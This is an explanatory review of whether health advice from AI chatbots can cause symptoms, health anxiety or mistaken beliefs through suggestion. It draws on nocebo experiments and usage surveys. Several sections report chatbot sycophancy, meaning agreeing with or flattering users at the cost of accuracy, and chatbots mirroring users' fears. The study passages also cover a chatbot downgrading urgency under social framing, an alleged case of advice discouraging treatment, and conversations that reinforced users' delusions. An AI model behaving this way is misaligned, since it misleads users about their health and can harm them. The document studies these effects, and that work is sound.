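# Can health advice from AI chatbots cause symptoms and health anxiety through suggestion?

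## The question, its terms and the scale of use

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now answer health questions for hundreds of millions of people, many of whom want to know what is causing a symptom. Doctors have long known that expecting a symptom can cause it, and that reading about an illness can make people afraid they have it. It is much less clear whether a conversation with a chatbot has either effect, or has a larger one than a search engine or a leaflet would.

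In a hypothetical case, a man who has had a dull headache since lunch asks a chatbot whether it could be a brain tumour. The chatbot replies that most headaches are harmless but that a tumour is one possible cause, and asks whether he has noticed blurred vision, nausea or tingling in his hands. He hadn't thought about his hands until then, but after he pays attention to them for a minute or so, the left one seems to tingle. He tells the chatbot, which replies that a headache with tingling deserves attention and asks about his balance.

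A doctor might ask some of the same questions, since the answers help to tell an ordinary headache from something dangerous. But the question about tingling was also a *suggestion*, meaning words or cues that lead a person to expect, notice or believe something about their own body. A suggestion can do this even when it is accurate, well meant and medically sensible.

### Symptoms, anxiety and mistaken beliefs

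The man may leave his desk with a new or stronger symptom, more anxiety, or a mistaken belief about what is wrong with him. Discussions of chatbots and hypochondria often treat these harms as one, although each can occur without the others.

The tingling is a symptom. Hands produce faint sensations all day, so he may have noticed one that was already there, or his expectation may have produced a new one. A *nocebo effect* occurs when a symptom appears or worsens because a person expects it, rather than through a physical or chemical cause. For example, someone may feel sick after swallowing a sugar pill that came with a warning about nausea. Similarly, in *mass psychogenic illness*, symptoms without a matching physical cause spread through a group, such as a school or factory, whose members see or hear of one another's illness.

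Neurologists use the term *functional symptom* for a real, involuntary symptom that comes from how the nervous system is working rather than from structural disease. Someone with a functional tremor, for example, cannot simply decide to stop shaking. Suggestion is one of the things that may contribute to such symptoms, but many people have them without any suggestion. So the claim that a chatbot's words brought on a symptom does not imply that the person imagined it or made it up.

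*State anxiety* is how anxious a person feels at a given moment; the man's might rise during the conversation and return to normal by dinner. *Health anxiety* is persistent, excessive worry about having or getting a serious illness, and it can last for years. People with health anxiety often engage in *reassurance seeking*, asking again and again to be told that they are not ill, which brings brief relief and then renewed doubt. A chatbot that repeatedly tells the man he is fine could therefore harm him without ever alarming him. *Cyberchondria* is repeated online searching about health that increases distress instead of relieving it. *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni, 2026) lists "hypochondria spirals" among the worries about these products, along with misdiagnosis and overreliance.

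A chatbot can also give someone a mistaken belief. Andrew Elnazir, a dentist interviewed in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026), has patients who arrive expecting a lot of dental work because of how a chatbot interpreted a photo of their teeth. Sometimes the dark spot that the chatbot took for a cavity is only a stain. Those patients have a false belief and some anxiety about the bill, but no toothache. A mistaken belief can also make someone worry too little. Tanatarova mentions a Florida man who is suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over advice that he alleges discouraged him from getting treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

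That lawsuit is about *triage*, deciding how urgently a person needs care. *Over-triage* sends people for care too soon, and *under-triage* sends them too late. A chatbot that never mentioned frightening illnesses would suggest very few symptoms, but it would also miss strokes.

Separating the outcomes clarifies what each finding can prove. For example, a study showing that chatbots give wrong diagnoses is evidence about what users might come to believe, but not that any of them developed a symptom such as a tingling hand.

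### The argument in four steps

The case that chatbots could cause symptoms or health anxiety through suggestion goes like this:

1. The chatbot mirrors the user's fear, or names symptoms that the user had not mentioned.
2. The user's expectation changes. An illness seems likelier, or a part of the body seems worth checking.
3. Symptoms or anxiety rise.
4. The user reports the change to the chatbot, which takes it into the next reply, and the cycle repeats.

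Four terms describe the start of the cycle. *Framing* means the assumptions and tone in a user's wording, apart from the facts reported. In the invented case, the fact is a dull headache since lunch, and the framing is the idea of a tumour. *Mirroring* is when a chatbot repeats or builds on the user's framing in its reply. *Belief adoption* goes further: the chatbot presents the illness a user proposes as its own leading diagnosis. The chatbot in the example mirrored the tumour framing without adopting the belief, since it still said that most headaches are harmless. *Pushback* is a user's disagreement with a chatbot's answer that adds no new medical facts. The man would have been pushing back if he had insisted that this was no ordinary headache without describing anything new about it. A chatbot that gives way to pushback can move from mirroring to belief adoption solely because the user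 seems convinced.

Framing can also make a reply more reassuring. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in *eClinicalMedicine*, describes a safety evaluation of OpenAI's health product in which the chatbot recommended less urgent care when family or friends in the scenario played down the symptoms.

A chatbot differs from a leaflet mainly because the user reports back to it. The leaflet in a box of pills also lists alarming symptoms, but the list stays the same however the reader feels, whereas the chatbot's next message depends on whether the man reports tingling. The chatbot has only his text to go on, so even if he reports the tingling honestly, it can't distinguish a sensation that its own question brought on from one with a neurological cause. His report may therefore look like independent evidence of a tumour when the chatbot's question caused the sensation.

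The argument can fail at any point. The man may read the list of symptoms, find that he has none of them and go back to work relieved, which is presumably what happens much of the time. His expectations may also change without affecting his body. Raising a frightening possibility can also be justified. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes a woman in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, had suddenly lost vision, which the family attributed to fatigue. ChatGPT warned of a hypertensive crisis and a possible stroke. The mother measured her blood pressure, found that the reading supported the warning, and went to hospital. OpenAI selected this success story, so it is weak evidence of how often such warnings are right, but it does show why a rule against ever alarming anyone would be a poor one.

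Most of the research deals with one link at a time, and much of it involved no chatbots. Nocebo experiments examine whether expectation produces symptoms. Studies of web searching examine whether looking things up raises anxiety, and whether anxious people then look up more. Tests of chatbots examine what the chatbot writes, and many of them use a *simulated patient*, a language model instructed to play a patient. Researchers can run thousands of conversations this way at low cost, but these tests show only what the chatbot writes, because a simulated patient cannot develop symptoms.

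### Why a chatbot might go along with a fear

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that developers first train on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. During a conversation, the model generates its reply a word or part of a word at a time, basing each prediction on everything written so far, including the user's messages. Once "brain tumour" appears in the conversation, sentences about brain tumours become more probable in the reply. This would produce some mirroring even if the developers did nothing to encourage it.

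Further training then changes which continuations the model is likely to produce. In one widely used method, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more replies of the kind they picked. This works well for making replies clear, polite and relevant. But people tend to like being agreed with. If the judges even slightly prefer replies that agree with them, the adjustment rewards agreement along with accuracy, and the training includes no separate signal to distinguish the two. The result is *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. Developers train against it, and measured rates vary a good deal between models and with how the question is asked.

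Developers aim for more than approval from ordinary users. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that hundreds of physicians help write realistic scenarios and detailed scoring guides for health conversations. These evaluations assess accuracy, safety, communication, context awareness, completeness and appropriate escalation. The list does not include how the person feels afterwards, although a physician could perhaps count an alarming tone under communication or safety. Completeness may even be bad for anxious users, since a more complete answer about headaches is likely to name more illnesses and more symptoms to check for.

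### How many people ask

In July 2026, OpenAI said that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health-related questions each week. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that the figure was 230 million in January. Both are the company's own counts, and they include people who want a healthier routine or help with a doctor's letter as well as people frightened by a headache.

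Polls give a better idea of who asks about symptoms, at least in the United States. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in late February and early March 2026. It found that 32% had used AI for information or advice about their physical or mental health in the past year, 27% had used it to look up symptoms or general information about physical conditions, and 16% had used it to help decide whether to seek medical care. In a separate poll that May, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

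*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026 that asked about symptoms more directly. A quarter said they use chatbots to figure out what is causing symptoms, and 34% use them for at least one of eight health reasons. These figures are close to KFF's. In OpenAI's own survey, a much higher share, three in five US adults, had used AI tools for their health or healthcare within three months. About a third seems the safer estimate, because KFF used probability samples meant to represent all adults and Pew's result is similar.

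Chat logs also show that health is a common subject. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from 65,689 adults who volunteered a year of their chats. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, more than any other subject, and 49% of the panel had at least one conversation in which it was a main or secondary subject. A broader count, which includes emotional support, puts health at 22% of conversations. About a quarter of those, or roughly one in eighteen of all conversations, are questions about a symptom or condition. People who volunteer their chat logs may not be typical, but the sample is very large.

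The time of day when people ask may also matter, because a worried person has fewer ways to check an answer at night. OpenAI reports that seven in ten US health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 am to 5 pm. But those nine hours are well under half of the day, so most conversations would fall outside them even if use were spread evenly. The Rutgers University figures are more informative, and show that health's share of conversations peaks at around 5 and 6 in the morning, at about one in eight.

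Some people ask a chatbot instead of calling their doctor. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) describes a 42-year-old Texan on weight-loss injections who consults ChatGPT rather than her doctor about any symptom she has. In the KFF poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider, but roughly four in ten did not.

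### The health products of 2026

Until recently, nearly all of this happened in general-purpose chatbots. Athni dates the large technology companies' first consumer health assistants to 2025, when Alphabet's subsidiary Verily released Verily Me. In January 2026, Amazon introduced an assistant for members of its One Medical clinics, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, and Anthropic introduced Claude for Healthcare. Microsoft announced Copilot Health in March. On 23 July, OpenAI opened its product to adult users across the United States as Health in ChatGPT. According to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026), Apple launched a chatbot within a research study in mid-November and says the chatbot will draw only on trusted medical research.

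Most of these assistants can read a user's medical records or the data from a watch or fitness app. A recent normal scan would give a chatbot good grounds to reassure the man with the headache, but his pulse and sleep data would also give it more small irregularities to mention, which could worry him. OpenAI also lets ChatGPT form memories from health conversations and use them in future chats unless the user turns memory off, so a fear he typed on Monday might still affect the replies on Thursday.

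OpenAI executives told reporters at the July launch that ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, according to Fierce Healthcare. A month earlier, a quarter of the adults in the Pew survey had said they use chatbots to find out what is causing their symptoms.

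## Theories of how a conversation could produce symptoms

In the headache example, the man's hand began to tingle after a chatbot asked about tingling. Psychologists and neurologists have several explanations for how that could happen, all older than today's chatbots. The explanations differ on whether he feels something new or only notices a sensation that was already there. Most of them address how a changed expectation leads to a symptom or to anxiety. Newer work on chatbots addresses the loop in which the user reports back and the chatbot responds.

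### Expectation

The simplest explanation is that people tend to feel what they expect to feel. *Risk factors associated with nocebo effects*, a 2024 review of reviews, cites a finding that nocebo effects depend most on four things: an explicit suggestion that an exposure causes symptoms, the sight of other people with symptoms, a belief that one has had a high dose, and a strong expectation of symptoms. A chatbot can easily make such a suggestion, and it could provide something like the sight of other patients by describing them.

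Fear at the time also seems to matter. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows* (Xanthos, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 59 studies in which nocebo effects were larger when experimenters had induced negative expectations and when state anxiety was high. A generally anxious disposition made no significant difference, so a normally calm person who is frightened might be as susceptible as a habitual worrier.

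If expectation causes the symptoms, they should match the suggestion. A question about tingling should produce tingling rather than nausea, and mostly in people who came to expect it. A bad mood can bring on bodily symptoms by itself, as *Physical Activity Decreases Somatic Symptom Distress in the Affect and Symptom Paradigm* notes. If chatbot users developed symptoms the conversation hadn't mentioned as often as symptoms it had, mood or stress would explain them better than expectation.

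### Attention and misattribution

According to the attention theory, the chatbot's question made the man notice a faint tingle already in his hand, which he would otherwise have ignored. Misattribution happens if he then takes the tingle as a sign of a tumour, when it may have come from leaning on his elbow.

In the best-known theory, symptoms and health anxiety reinforce each other. Barsky and Wyshak proposed it in 1990 under the name *somatosensory amplification*, and Van den Bergh, Witthöft and colleagues set out its steps in *Symptoms and the body*. Stress raises physical arousal, for example by making the heart beat faster. Someone who fears illness pays more attention to their body and so notices weaker sensations. They attribute these to disease, which frightens them and raises their arousal further. Sensations that could be misread are common. In a German survey of 2,552 people, 81.6%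 reported at least one medically unexplained symptom that impaired them at least mildly.

The evidence for the circle is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. People with many unexplained symptoms do report that they scan their bodies for signs of illness. But the most extensive studies that Van den Bergh and colleagues reviewed found no significant difference between them and healthy people in heart rate, breathing or the stress hormone cortisol. Laboratory tests of attention to illness-related material gave mixed results. In experiments on detecting a faint touch, people who reported more symptoms were also more likely to report touches that had not happened. Closer attention to the body should have made them more accurate, but they were less accurate. Many of the studies were of people with long-standing symptoms, though, and may have little bearing on a healthy man who spends one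 minute thinking about his hand.

There is better evidence that misattribution causes anxiety than that it causes symptoms. In one population study, people who interpreted bodily sensations catastrophically were more afraid of those sensations and more worried about illness 18 months later, but did not have more physical symptoms. If that result holds up, a chatbot that encourages people to misread their sensations would mainly cause health anxiety.

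Theories based on attention and expectation also make different predictions about the chatbot's wording. If attention causes the tingling, a neutral question about the man's hands should produce about as much of it as the same question asked in connection with a tumour, and the tingling should fade once he is absorbed in something else. Distraction generally eases functional symptoms, according to *Virtual reality in functional neurological disorder*. If only the question connected with a tumour produced tingling, attention alone could not explain it.

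### Perception as inference

A more ambitious theory treats every bodily feeling as an estimate. The brain constantly predicts the body's signals and compares its predictions with the signals that arrive. The person feels a compromise between the two. The prediction is called a *prior*, and the brain weights the prior and the incoming signals by their *precision*, roughly how reliable it takes each to be.

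In the simplest version of the mathematics, the result is a weighted average:

felt intensity = (prior precision × expected intensity + signal precision × signalled intensity) ÷ (prior precision + signal precision)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the man expects tingling at 6 on a ten-point scale and the signals from his hand amount to 1. If the signals are three times as precise as the expectation, he feels (1 × 6 + 3 × 1) ÷ 4, or about 2. If the expectation is three times as precise as the signals, he feels (3 × 6 + 1 × 1) ÷ 4, or nearly 5, even though his hand is in the same state.

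In *A Bayesian account of 'hysteria'*, Edwards, Adams and colleagues (2012) use this idea to explain functional symptoms. They propose that attention gives an abnormal prior too much precision, so it overwhelms the evidence from the senses. This can also produce movement, because the motor system moves the body to match the sensations the brain predicts. On their theory, such symptoms feel involuntary because attention helped to create the percept but did not predict its content, so the person experiences it as something that happened to them. Edwards and colleagues exclude cases where people misread normal sensations as serious illness, although they think the framework may be relevant there. Their theory therefore explains symptoms much more than it explains fear of illness.

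*Explaining symptoms in general practice* (van Boven, Lucassen and colleagues, 2026) points out that prior expectations should matter most when the body's signals are weak, ambiguous or fluctuating. Anxiety gives expectations even more weight. In the paper's example, a patient who has had a heart attack feels alarming pain where someone else, with the same signal from the chest, would feel minor tension. Each episode can also shape the next, because the brain's past conclusions inform its predictions, so a man whose hand tingled on Monday may be more likely to feel tingling on Tuesday.

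This theory explains why people felt touches that never came, which amplification does not. Its weakness is that it can explain almost any outcome after the fact, because researchers can attribute any symptom to a strong prior and any absence of symptoms to precise signals. Van Boven and colleagues concede that doctors cannot measure the balance between the two in an individual patient. But the theory does make at least one testable prediction, which is that suggestion should change faint, vague sensations such as tingling, dizziness and tiredness much more than strong, well-located ones such as the pain of a burn. Evidence that a chatbot's words affected both equally would count against the theory.

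### How a list of causes or symptoms can mislead

A conversation can also mislead someone through ordinary mistakes about probability, without changing any bodily sensation. The numbers in the next two examples are invented.

Suppose the chance of a tumour, for someone with a headache like the man's, is 1 in 10,000. The chatbot lists tension, dehydration, eye strain, migraine and a tumour as possible causes, but gives no odds. If the man treats the five as equally likely, he will put the chance of a tumour at 1 in 5, which is 2,000 times too high, even though every item on the list is accurate. Few people would weigh the causes exactly equally, but even a slight shift towards equal weights would greatly overstate so rare a risk.

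Suppose the chatbot asks the man about ten common sensations, such as a stiff neck, tired eyes and tingling, and that he has a 15% chance of having each one on any given day, independently of the others. Even if he is well, the chance that he has at least one is about 80% (1 − 0.85¹⁰). If the chatbot asked about only three, the chance would be 39%. Real sensations tend to occur together, which would usually make these percentages somewhat lower.

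A "yes" to one of the ten questions is therefore very weak evidence of a tumour. Even if each sensation were twice as common in people with tumours, about 97% of people with tumours would have at least one, compared with 80% of healthy people. Learning that the man has at least one should raise his chance of having a tumour only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.2 in 10,000. But he may take it as confirmation, and a chatbot that builds on his answer may do the same.

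A researcher could easily test for these errors by asking people to estimate the chance of each illness before and after they read a chatbot's list. If their estimates stayed close to the real odds, these errors could not explain how the chatbot's words lead to a false belief.

### How reassurance keeps health anxiety going

If the chatbot instead tells the man, correctly, that he almost certainly has no tumour, most people in his position would probably stop worrying. Someone with health anxiety may feel relieved only briefly and then ask again.

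The usual explanation for why people keep seeking reassurance is that the relief it brings encourages them to ask again. Because they ask whenever doubt returns, they never learn that it would have faded without an answer. No honest answer can remove the doubt completely, since even "almost certainly harmless" leaves something to worry about.

Even medical tests do not reliably reassure people. Xanthos cites a review of 14 trials, with 3,828 patients at low risk of serious disease, in which diagnostic testing had no clear overall effect on worry about illness or on anxiety. Patients who had the tests were about as likely as the others to have symptoms more than three months later. One reason may be that a normal result leaves the symptom unexplained. Van Boven and colleagues add that repeated testing can strengthen the belief that something is wrong.

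A chatbot removes most of the practical limits on asking health questions. A doctor has a waiting list and a spouse eventually loses patience, but a chatbot will answer the same question repeatedly, at any hour. Its answers may vary slightly, and an anxious person can find new grounds for doubt in the differences. This makes a link with cyberchondria plausible, but Aadam, Daahiye and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality*, call it a hypothesis and say that direct evidence for it remains limited.

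If the hypothesis is right, anxiety should fall after each reply and then return, and people with health anxiety should keep asking the same question. Lasting relief and less frequent questions would be evidence against it.

### What a chatbot might add

Blease (2025), in *Placebo, Nocebo, and Machine Learning*, argues that chatbots could affect expectations more strongly than leaflets or search results because of how they write. Patients' expectations depend partly on how competent and caring a clinician seems, and chatbots write quickly, fluently and confidently, with frequent expressions of concern. Users often respond to them as if they were people. These qualities could strengthen a placebo effect when the message is hopeful and a nocebo effect when it is frightening or wrong. Blease is writing mainly about mental health care and says that direct evidence is lacking. An experimenter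 could test whether style matters by giving people the same medical content either in a chatbot's warm, fluent style or as a plain list, then comparing their symptoms.

Other researchers have focused on the feedback loop between user and chatbot. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) is named after the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. In this account, the chatbot's agreement seems to come from a knowledgeable outsider, so the user becomes surer of the belief. The user's next message then pushes the chatbot further in the same direction.

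The researchers illustrated this with 300 simulated conversations about a worker whose team had not invited them to lunch. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the worker and another played the chatbot. Paranoia in one side's message predicted paranoia in the other's next message, with coefficients of 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user. But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to adopt one of six personas, some of which reinforced paranoia. The simulation shows that the loop can occur between two language models, but it doesn't measure how often it occurs with real users.

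Careful reasoning may not protect a user from a sycophantic chatbot. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model in which the user updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. In each round she states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two relevant facts and mentions one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever fact best supports the opinion she has just stated. She assumes the sycophantic chatbot's choice is random too.

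The user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. With an impartial chatbot, she very rarely became 99% sure of the false claim within 100 rounds. The rate rose significantly when one reply in ten was sycophantic, even if the chatbot could mention only true facts. Warning users about sycophancy helped but did not eliminate the problem. So a chatbot could in principle convince someone that they have a brain tumour using only accurate statements about brain tumours.

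In the model, it takes more evidence to convince someone of a rare illness than of a claim they already think is as likely as not. Each supporting fact multiplies the odds by 1.5, so a user who starts at even odds needs to hear 12 more facts for the false claim than against it to reach 99% confidence. A user who starts at 1 in 10,000 needs 35 more. But someone who has read the list of five causes and put the chance of a tumour at 1 in 5 needs only 15 more, so misjudging the odds at the start makes it much easier to become convinced of the tumour later. The user in the model also voices an opinion only in proportion to how strongly she believes it, whereas a frightened person may keep mentioning a tumour they think is unlikely. A chatbot that responds to those mentions could mislead them sooner than the model implies.

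The closest thing to evidence from real conversations is a study of delusions, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026). The researchers analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Many believed that the chatbot was sentient. The researchers used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion, then estimated how earlier messages affected the chance that later ones would do so.

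A model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the data much better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot's next message, but that effect halved in less than half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker but lasted nearly twice as long. The chatbot's earlier messages had the largest influence, on average roughly tripling the odds that it would endorse a delusion in later ones. Each of the other influences raised the odds by less than half.

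The participants had had severe experiences, and most came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. The analysis also shows only that some messages predict later ones, not that they cause them. Still, it suggests that sycophancy may be only part of the problem. A chatbot that has called tingling worrying may keep doing so because of its own earlier message. If so, the man would probably get a less alarming reply by describing the same symptoms in a new conversation with the chatbot's memory turned off. A reply that was just as alarming would suggest that his wording was the cause.

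It is unclear how far any of this applies to bodily symptoms. Unlike someone with a theory about sentient chatbots, a worried user can check their body for evidence after every message. The inference account implies that what they feel will often seem to confirm their fear. But symptoms such as headaches also go away, which is evidence against the fear.

### The case that conversation calms people

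Conversation might also have the opposite effect. Unlike a page of links, a chatbot can ask the man how long he has had the headache, whether he slept badly or whether he skipped his usual coffee. It can then tell him that a tumour is very unlikely and give him rough odds. In the first invented example, stating the odds of 1 in 10,000 would correct the whole error, provided he believed it.

Mentioning symptoms doesn't always do harm. The 2026 review *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions* describes a study of psychiatric outpatients in which detailed information about side effects was associated with fewer problems from them and fewer patients stopping treatment. Wording may also make a difference. Blease suggests telling patients that 80% of people do not get side effects rather than that 20% do, and thinks chatbots could do this more consistently than tired clinicians. Nocebo effects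 can also be reduced, at least in the laboratory, where *Verbal modeling, counterconditioning, and operant conditioning are effective in nocebo hyperalgesia attenuation* found that new information and experience lessened pain that participants had learned to expect. Some chatbot users also report feeling calmer.

If the optimists are right, people who talk to a chatbot should end up less anxious than people who read the same facts on a page, and should have no more symptoms. The reassurance account also predicts less anxiety immediately after the conversation, so finding it then would fit both views. To distinguish between them, researchers would have to ask people about their anxiety again some days later and record how often each person had gone back to the chatbot in the meantime.

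## Experiments in which suggestion produced symptoms

Psychologists have directly tested many times whether words can make a healthy person feel ill. They used sugar pills, sham devices and actors rather than chatbots. Their results bear on the third step of the argument, in which a changed expectation leads to symptoms.

*Moderators of nocebo effects in controlled experiments* (Stein, Heller and colleagues, 2025) combined 105 experiments with 5,017 participants. On average, the nocebo procedures made symptoms worse by 0.50 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.62). If symptom scores follow a bell curve, the average person who went through a nocebo procedure felt worse than about 69% of those who did not. Verbal suggestion and watching other people fall ill had similar, moderate effects.

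Sham devices and conditioning had larger effects. In conditioning, the experimenter pairs a cue with something actually unpleasant, for example by turning up a heat probe whenever a light comes on. *Placebo and Nocebo Effects Across Symptoms* (Wolters, Peerdeman and Evers, 2019) reviewed experiments on breathlessness, fatigue, nausea and itch, and found that words combined with conditioning generally worked better than words alone, which are all a chatbot can use.

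### Symptoms that would have occurred anyway

*Positive social modeling attenuates nocebo side effects* (Saunders, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of drug trials with more than half a million participants. Nearly three-quarters of the people taking a placebo reported side effects, often at rates similar to those of people taking the drug. Not all of these symptoms can be attributed to a nocebo effect, because people also get headaches and feel tired when they are taking nothing.

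*Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions* distinguishes the nocebo *response*, which is any worsening after a sham treatment, from the nocebo *effect*, which is the part of that worsening caused by expectation or another psychological influence. As an invented example, if 30 in 100 people taking a sugar pill had a headache during a month-long trial, and 25 in 100 similar people taking nothing did too, the nocebo response would be 30 headaches and the nocebo effect would be the difference between the groups, which is 5.

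Drug trials seldom include a group that takes nothing, so they usually cannot separate symptoms caused by expectation from symptoms people would have had anyway. One review cites an estimate that up to 78% of the muscle symptoms people report on statins, which lower cholesterol, may come from the nocebo effect. Comparing a statin with a placebo shows how many of these symptoms the drug did not cause. Measuring how many came from expectation also requires a period without any tablets.

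A count of chatbot users who felt worse after asking about a symptom would have the same problem, since many of them asked because they were already falling ill.

### A warning about a capsule

Saunders and colleagues included an untreated group in their own experiment. They told 160 healthy students at the University of Sydney that the study was about "Vitatril", a new cognitive enhancer linked to mild headaches and dizziness. A researcher in a lab coat gave 128 of them a capsule that contained only lactose, and the other 32 took nothing. Everyone waited 15 minutes, did an attention test and then rated ten symptoms.

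Headache and dizziness rose more in the students who had taken the capsule. The difference was about 0.48 standard deviations, close to the average that Stein and colleagues found. The groups did not differ significantly on the eight symptoms that the warning hadn't mentioned. This pattern fits the expectation theory better than an explanation based on stress or mood.

Half of those who took the capsule also met a man who worked for the researchers but posed as a participant and complained of a headache and some dizziness. Meeting him made no significant difference, perhaps because the warning had already produced most of the symptoms that suggestion could produce. Half had also seen a short clip of a man who felt fine after taking the capsule, which reduced their symptoms. The figure of 0.48 therefore probably understates the effect in people given only negative information.

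However, the untreated students had read and heard the same warning about headaches and dizziness, but did not swallow a capsule. The experiment therefore measured the effect of taking something people had been warned about. If the warning alone caused headaches, it would have done so in both groups, and comparing them would not have revealed this.

### Watching someone else feel sick

In other experiments, participants took no pill and instead watched someone report feeling unwell. *Socially Acquired Nocebo Effects Generalize but Are Not Attenuated by Choice* (Saunders, Colagiuri and Barnes, 2023) describes three experiments conducted over Zoom with 336 adults, who received virtual-reality headsets by post. Of these, 267 watched "Julian" try virtual reality and report nausea, discomfort and an unsettled stomach, then took a short virtual rollercoaster ride themselves. The other 69 took the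 ride before they saw him. Participants believed Julian was on the call, but he was an actor in a pre-recorded video.

On a 30-point scale covering Julian's three symptoms, scores rose by 4.5 points among those who had watched him first and by 1.1 among the others. The effect was about as large when Julian had supposedly been doing aerobatics instead of riding a rollercoaster, so the suggestion carried over between similar experiences. The third experiment had no comparison group of its own, which weakens the pooled figures, but the first two both did, and both found a difference.

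People who had watched Julian expected to feel sicker and were more anxious before their own ride. In separate analyses, expectation accounted for only about a quarter of the effect on symptoms, and state anxiety for only about a fifth. The study measured expectation with a single question, which may be too crude to capture what people expect. Participants may also have exaggerated their symptoms a little to agree with Julian, who seemed to be watching them.

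The effect was less clear in a similar online experiment. *Exploring the Potential of Positive Attribute Framing to Reduce Observational Learning* found that watching someone feel sick increased participants' nausea but not their overall virtual-reality sickness scores.

### Believing that a signal is on

Some people report headaches, tiredness and other symptoms that they attribute to phones or Wi-Fi. According to *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?*, these people cannot detect electromagnetic fields in double-blind tests, where neither they nor the researchers know whether the equipment is on. A sham exposure can bring on their symptoms.

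Eltiti, Wallace and colleagues (2007), in *Does Short-Term Exposure to Mobile Phone Base Station Signals Increase Symptoms*, tested 56 people who considered themselves sensitive to such signals and 120 who did not. Participants knew when a signal like a phone mast's was on in the first tests, but not in later ones. Verrender, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *What is the effect of alarmist media and radiofrequency electromagnetic field (RF‐EMF)*, report that in this and similar trials, symptoms got worse when people knew the signal was on, but did not differ between real and sham signals when nobody knew which was being used.

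Verrender and colleagues then ran an experiment that separated fear of a hazard from the belief that one is exposed to it. Half of their 144 healthy participants watched 15 minutes of a documentary about the dangers of wireless technology, and the other half watched scientists answer questions about the universe. Afterward, each person sat between two antennas. For half of each group, the researchers switched on a phone-like signal and a meter beeped and flashed to show that it was on, while for the rest the meter stayed silent.

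Participants rated 34 symptoms from 0 to 100. On average, the total rose by 138 points among those who knew the signal was on and fell by 48 among those who knew it was off, a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations. The signal was real, so a physical effect could have contributed to this difference, but the double-blind trials make that unlikely.

The alarming documentary made people think that phones and Wi-Fi were more dangerous, but it had no detectable effect on their symptoms, whether the signal was on or off. Three earlier experiments, one of them by the same group, had found that alarmist media increased symptoms. In another experiment, people rated a stimulus to the skin as more intense while a fake Wi-Fi signal was supposedly on, whether or not they had seen a frightening film. The evidence on alarming media is therefore mixed, while people's belief that they are being exposed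 has a much more consistent effect.

Beliefs about an exposure can affect symptoms even when the exposure is real. In *Symptoms in Response to Controlled Diesel Exhaust More Closely Reflect Exposure Perception*, healthy people breathed either diesel exhaust or filtered air, and their symptoms matched what they thought they were breathing more closely than what they actually breathed.

### Physical measurements

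These results all rely on participants' own reports of how they felt, and participants who guess which symptoms the researchers are looking for may report them. Physical measurements partly protect against this, although people can also try less hard on a strength test.

*Avoidance of nocebo effects by coincident naming of treatment benefits* reports that patients awaiting surgery lost 16.9% of their arm strength after hearing ordinary information about the risks of a treatment. Healthy volunteers in an earlier experiment lost 11.0%. Tired muscles might have contributed, because the researchers compared each person with their own baseline. But tiredness would not explain why naming the benefits together with the risks neutralised the loss.

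*Negative expectations and measurable movement mechanics* (Burgos-Tirado, Léonard and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 studies of healthy adults and found that negative expectations impaired movement in half of them. In the largest study, researchers told 527 competitive athletes that a supplement, which was actually inert, would slow them down. After taking it, the athletes sprinted slower by about a third of a standard deviation.

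Results in people who are already ill are also inconsistent. *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions* describes an experiment with 17 people with asthma, in which a marker of airway inflammation rose when researchers described a harmless stimulus as an asthma trigger, but participants' symptom ratings did not rise significantly. In two experiments on Parkinson's disease, with 24 patients each, suggesting that symptoms would worsen affected one kind of arm movement but had no overall effect on tremor. The students and others in Verrender and colleagues' experiment showed no change in the stress hormone cortisol, even when they reported many more symptoms.

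Physical changes can happen, but researchers do not find them reliably. Many nocebo symptoms may be changes in what people feel, without any change that current instruments detect in the rest of the body.

### Open questions and checklists

People in drug trials report more symptoms when researchers give them a checklist than when researchers ask open questions. A chatbot that asks a man with a headache about blurred vision, nausea and tingling is in effect giving him a checklist.

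*How experiences become data* compares a general question about health with a checklist in trials of malaria and HIV drugs. Researchers asked participants the general question first and then went through the checklist. In South Africa, 16 people mentioned 23 adverse events in answer to the general question, and the checklist added 20. In Tanzania, 76 people mentioned 6, and the checklist added 1. Later in-depth interviews with some participants added one more event across the two countries.

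Most of the extra reports probably reflect better recall rather than new symptoms, because the checklists also increased reports of medical history and past medicine use, which a question cannot change. In Tanzania they raised the number of medical history items reported from 285 to 530, and in South Africa they raised the number of medicines people said they had used from 17 to 40. Some people may have said yes by mistake.

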